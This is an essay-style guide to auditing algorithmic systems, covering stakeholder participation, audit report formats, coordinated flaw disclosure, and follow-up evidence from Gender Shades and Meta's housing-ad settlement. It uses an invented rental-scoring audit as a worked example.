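**Consultation can be a formality.** An organisation can hold meetings, ignore what it hears and then advertise that it listened. An audit lead at a social media company said of workshops with stakeholders, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code". Amsterdam did change its variables after hearing from the council, but it rejected the main recommendation and later cited the council's input as an example of participation. Participants need the right to withdraw publicly and to publish their own statement, so that readers can compare what they asked for with what changed.

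**It gets people to work for nothing.** The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, objects that user audits and bounty contests largely shift the burden of auditing away from the companies. This objection fits the Twitter case, where thousands of people did testing that the company should have done. Paying them would help, but *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes how companies struggle to recruit and reward user auditors and to act on what they report. Companies should do the routine testing themselves and ask the public only for what their own staff can't supply.

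Seventeen volunteers or twelve council members can't represent everyone a system affects in a city. How much this matters depends on their task. Finding harms requires participants with varied experience, but one person's report is enough to establish a harm if the auditor can confirm it with a test. Weighing one group's losses against another's requires a broader sample, or delegates whom the affected people have chosen. Auditors should therefore report which of these tasks the participants had, how the auditors selected them and where the participants disagreed.

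**Affected people can contribute without technical expertise.** AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* acknowledges that users often don't have the computing skills, time or resources to investigate a system methodically. They can also be wrong about how it works, as some Yelp users probably were about the review filter, so auditors should test such theories before publishing them. But experts have blind spots too. Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after the launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The Participation Council didn't need to understand Smart Check's mathematics to ask whether a 3 percent fraud rate justified scoring every applicant.

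## Publishing findings and getting them acted on

Someone other than the auditor usually has to act on an audit's findings. Diakopoulos argued in November 2026 that audits don't guarantee accountability, because the people who receive the findings still have to understand and apply them. They also need the power to do so. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, understood Smart Check well enough to object to it but couldn't stop it.

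### Accountability forums

An accountability forum is a body that can demand an explanation, pass judgment and impose consequences. The idea comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out his definition in detail. The forum may be one person, an organisation or the general public. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs to the forum and may demand an explanation.

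Few forums can question a developer, pass judgment and impose penalties. A newspaper can do the first two, but its only sanction is embarrassment. A court can do all three, but only after someone brings a case. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore describes accountability as a relationship between the developer, the regulator and the public, in which courts often settle disputes about harm. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) stresses sanctions because they can compel a developer to answer questions and change the system.

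Before publishing, an auditor can list which bodies have each of these powers over the system and send the findings to enough of them to cover every power.

### What a usable report states

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give its scope, what it excluded and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations. The report should also list any access the auditor asked for and didn't get. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, a practice they trace to financial auditing standards.

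Auditors need to state how confident they are in each finding separately, because they may have measured a gap precisely but have only a rough idea of its cause. Diakopoulos says they should also report thresholds and sampling limits. A company that can't attack the methods has less room to dispute what the findings mean for it.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this information, with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them (headed "integrity"), and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

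The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published from 2023 to early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) under each heading. The average was 1.25 for what was evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero for integrity, so the only points came from the 13 that were developers' own documents. No report explained what would make its findings out of date. METR's 2026 reports are much better on integrity because they disclose payment, conflicts of interest and redactions.

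Someone who wants to act on a finding also needs to know which design choice it concerns and who can change that choice. The invented card below adds both. It describes a housing association that uses a vendor's score to reject rental applicants.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Two statisticians and a housing lawyer from a university; none has worked for the vendor or the association |
| What | Version 4.2 of the score, as used from January to June 2026. The auditors didn't check whether it predicts unpaid rent |
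| How | Compared rejection rates for 4,000 applicants, 1,000 of them on housing benefit, then rescored everyone without the eviction cases that landlords had lost |
| Access and resources | Thirty working days with the software and the applications. The vendor refused access to its training data and engineers |
| Integrity | The city council chose the auditors and paid a fixed fee. The vendor removed two paragraphs on how it weights variables; this doesn't affect the findings |
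| Review | Another statistician reran the code. Readers can send corrections to the lead auditor |
| Finding 1 (high confidence) | The association rejected 30 percent of applicants on housing benefit and 18 percent of the others |
| Finding 2 (moderate confidence) | Eviction cases that landlords lost account for two thirds of the gap. Without them the rates are 21 and 17 percent, and 120 more applicants pass. This assumes complete court records |
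| Design choice | Counting every eviction case, whoever won. The vendor can change this; until it does, the association can review affected applications by hand |
| Valid until | The vendor retrains the score, the association moves the cut-off, or a year passes |

### Getting findings to people who can act

Auditors often tell the company before they publish, so that it can correct errors and start repairs. The Gender Shades researchers sent their paper, with the companies' names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, on December 19, 2017. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later, in February 2018. IBM had updated its software by the time the researchers presented the study that month, and they presented its new results too. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes this procedure, which Joy Buolamwini helped carry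 out as a co-author of the Gender Shades study.

The procedure comes from computer security, where researchers have spent about 30 years developing coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher reports a weakness to the software's vendor, gives the vendor time to fix it, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes extending this to non-security flaws in machine-learning models.

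How much notice an auditor should give a company before publishing depends on the flaw. If an auditor finds a prompt that gets bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot, early publication helps people who want to make bombs. Nobody can similarly exploit the news that a welfare model is biased, and each week of delay means another week of unfair decisions. A few weeks is usually enough for such a finding, and the notice should state the publication date so that the company can't keep postponing it.

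One flaw may also affect several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that a researcher may have to fill in a separate form for each recipient. The forms range from 7 fields to 53, and only three systems accept anonymous reports. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

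Their own tool, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher write one report and send it to many recipients:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
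2. The researcher fills in at least six fields, with more available for anyone who can give more detail.
3. The tool produces a standard report that other software can read. The researcher can download it or send it to a chosen set of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

Security researchers tried early versions of the tool on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed several confusing parts. Nobody has measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't prepare submissions for regulators, so an auditor with a legal complaint still has to file it separately.

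#### Regulators, courts, politicians and the press

If the company does nothing, the auditor needs someone who can put pressure on it. A regulator needs to know which rule the company may have broken. A court needs evidence that will survive cross-examination, so the auditor should keep the data and code. An elected council can refuse to pay for a system or vote to stop using it, and press coverage can push any of these bodies to act.

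Birhane and colleagues compared 341 academic audits with work by newsrooms, campaign groups, law firms, regulators and consultancies. Only some of the audits had led to documented change, and journalists' audits had the greatest effect. The comparison favours journalism because it relies on two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field, ProPublica and The Markup. Auditors can make more use of the study's finding that audits work better when they name a specific target and make a specific demand. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, took this approach when it helped to reverse the use of an algorithm to grade school-leaving exams.

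Different readers need different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to the company's board, its relevant executives and sometimes regulators. The public would get a summary, along with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them only at a high level.

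People affected by the system need an even shorter version, so they can see whether the finding concerns them and what they can do. For the invented audit, it might read: "Did we refuse you a flat between January and June 2026? If a landlord once took you to court and lost, our decision may have been wrong. You have until March 31 to ask for a new decision." The association should send this directly to applicants, because few of them will look for an audit report.

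### The Gender Shades follow-up

The best-known evidence that publishing findings changes AI systems is Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to Gender Shades. The original audit, in May 2017, tested three companies' gender classifiers on photographs of parliamentarians, roughly balanced by sex and skin type. On August 21, 2018, the researchers repeated the test on new versions of the same products. They also tested classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study hadn't named.

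The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
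| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, which had been the highest, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon's software still misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

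The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because neither has a score from 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast. The researchers also didn't assign companies to the two groups at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit. The better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and that the largest improvements were for the group the audit had highlighted.

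The companies may also have improved more on this test than in general. The researchers hadn't released the photographs, but their paper gave enough information for someone to assemble a similar set.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 percent confidence. A company that chooses the confidence threshold for its own re-test can make a partial fix look nearly complete.

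### What companies fix after an audit

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. By then Amazon had also been publicly audited, in the follow-up. The gap in classifying gender was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for this task.

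When the same products estimated people's ages, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly tested them. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because there are no earlier age scores and Clarifai's age gap was only 11 points. *Two-Face* (2021) notes that several other face recognition audits after Gender Shades also found disparities, and argues for regular testing by outsiders.

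A fix can also harm people. IBM built a large face-recognition dataset to make its software work better for more groups. It took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to that use.

#### Meta's repair to housing ads

In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over discrimination in how it showed housing ads, a problem that journalists and researchers had documented. Meta agreed to adjust its bidding so that the audience for each ad would more closely match the people eligible to see it. The settlement measures the mismatch like this:

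mismatch = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of | share of eligible views − share of actual views |

If men and women should each receive half the views but men receive 40 percent, the mismatch is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7 percent must have a gender mismatch of no more than 10 percent, and 81 percent must meet the same limit for estimated race.

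A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta complies. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies, but it has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no ads of its own.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of ads at $20 a copy. In each pair, one copy ran under Meta's new system and the other ran without it. In the 18 pairs that tested race, every copy without the system exceeded the 10 percent limit and every copy with it met the limit. This result is somewhat circular, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the corrected ads.

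Their other main results don't depend on that estimate. The system reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02 percent. The settlement counts views and sets no minimum audience, so Meta could satisfy it while showing a housing ad to fewer people. When the researchers split an ad's budget equally between groups, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

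Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. The researchers tested this with one hair-product ad, shown to three audiences. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the people who saw the ad were Black. That fell to 43 or 44 percent when the researchers labelled it a housing ad, but only to between 55 and 60 percent when they labelled it a job or credit ad. The test was small, but it suggests that Meta's fix was weaker where no settlement set a target.

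### Responses, re-tests and appeals

The developer or deployer should answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, stating whether it accepts the finding, what it will change, who is responsible and when the work will be finished. If it rejects a finding, it should explain why. Brundage and colleagues suggest including the company's responses in the final audit record where appropriate. They also imagine an oversight body running a public tracker of each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Adding the promised dates to the tracker would make missed deadlines easy to spot.

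Someone outside the organisation should then repeat the original test under the same rules, so that the results can be compared. Experience with face recognition and housing ads suggests also adding new cases, a related task that the first audit didn't cover, and a measure of what happens to people overall. For the housing association, the auditor could rescore the original 4,000 applicants, add those from the next six months, and check whether the repair had moved the gap to another group, such as single parents.

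Repairing a system doesn't reverse its old decisions. The 120 applicants in the hypothetical audit would still have no flat, and most wouldn't know that a discredited variable had counted against them. The association should find them in its records and offer each a new decision by someone who hasn't seen the old score and has the power to overrule it. Other applicants should be able to appeal, since the audit may have missed errors that affected them. A log of their reasons for appealing would help the next auditor decide what to check.

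*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studies 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems through complaints, lawsuits, protests and other means. It treats compensation for individuals and changes to the system as separate outcomes. An organisation could therefore settle with the few people who complain and leave the system unchanged, so someone should review the complaints for patterns.

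The audit report should also say which changes would require a new audit. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning, changed components and a new context of use as examples. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of such changes in advance, but acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change to a frontier model should count. The triggers are easier to specify for a scoring tool, where new training data, a new variable, a different cut-off or use on a new group of people could each prompt an audit.

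### Signs that an audit is failing

Pi and colleagues found that organisations respond to challenges in six main ways: they deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, restrict people's ability to challenge the system, justify the algorithm, avoid scrutiny, or delay and make tactical concessions. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so they can't say how often each response occurs. Auditors can still prepare for these responses. For example, an organisation will find it harder to deny responsibility if the report names the person who can change the disputed design choice.

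Some warning signs appear soon after publication:

- The deadline passes without an answer. The auditor should publish the date on which the organisation received the findings, so that readers can see how long it has been silent.
- The company cites the audit for more than it tested, as HireVue did, and the auditor doesn't correct it.
- The company announces that it has fixed the problem but used a different threshold or test, or won't let anyone else check.
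- The company has removed so much evidence that nobody else can judge the main finding, as with METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

Other failures take longer to notice, such as the missing audits under New York City's law. A regulator may impose a penalty it can't collect. According to Pi and colleagues, the face-recognition company Clearview AI has not complied with fines under European privacy law, and it has no establishment or assets in the EU. A public promise to change can also weaken once attention moves elsewhere, so Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat carrying out the promise as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.
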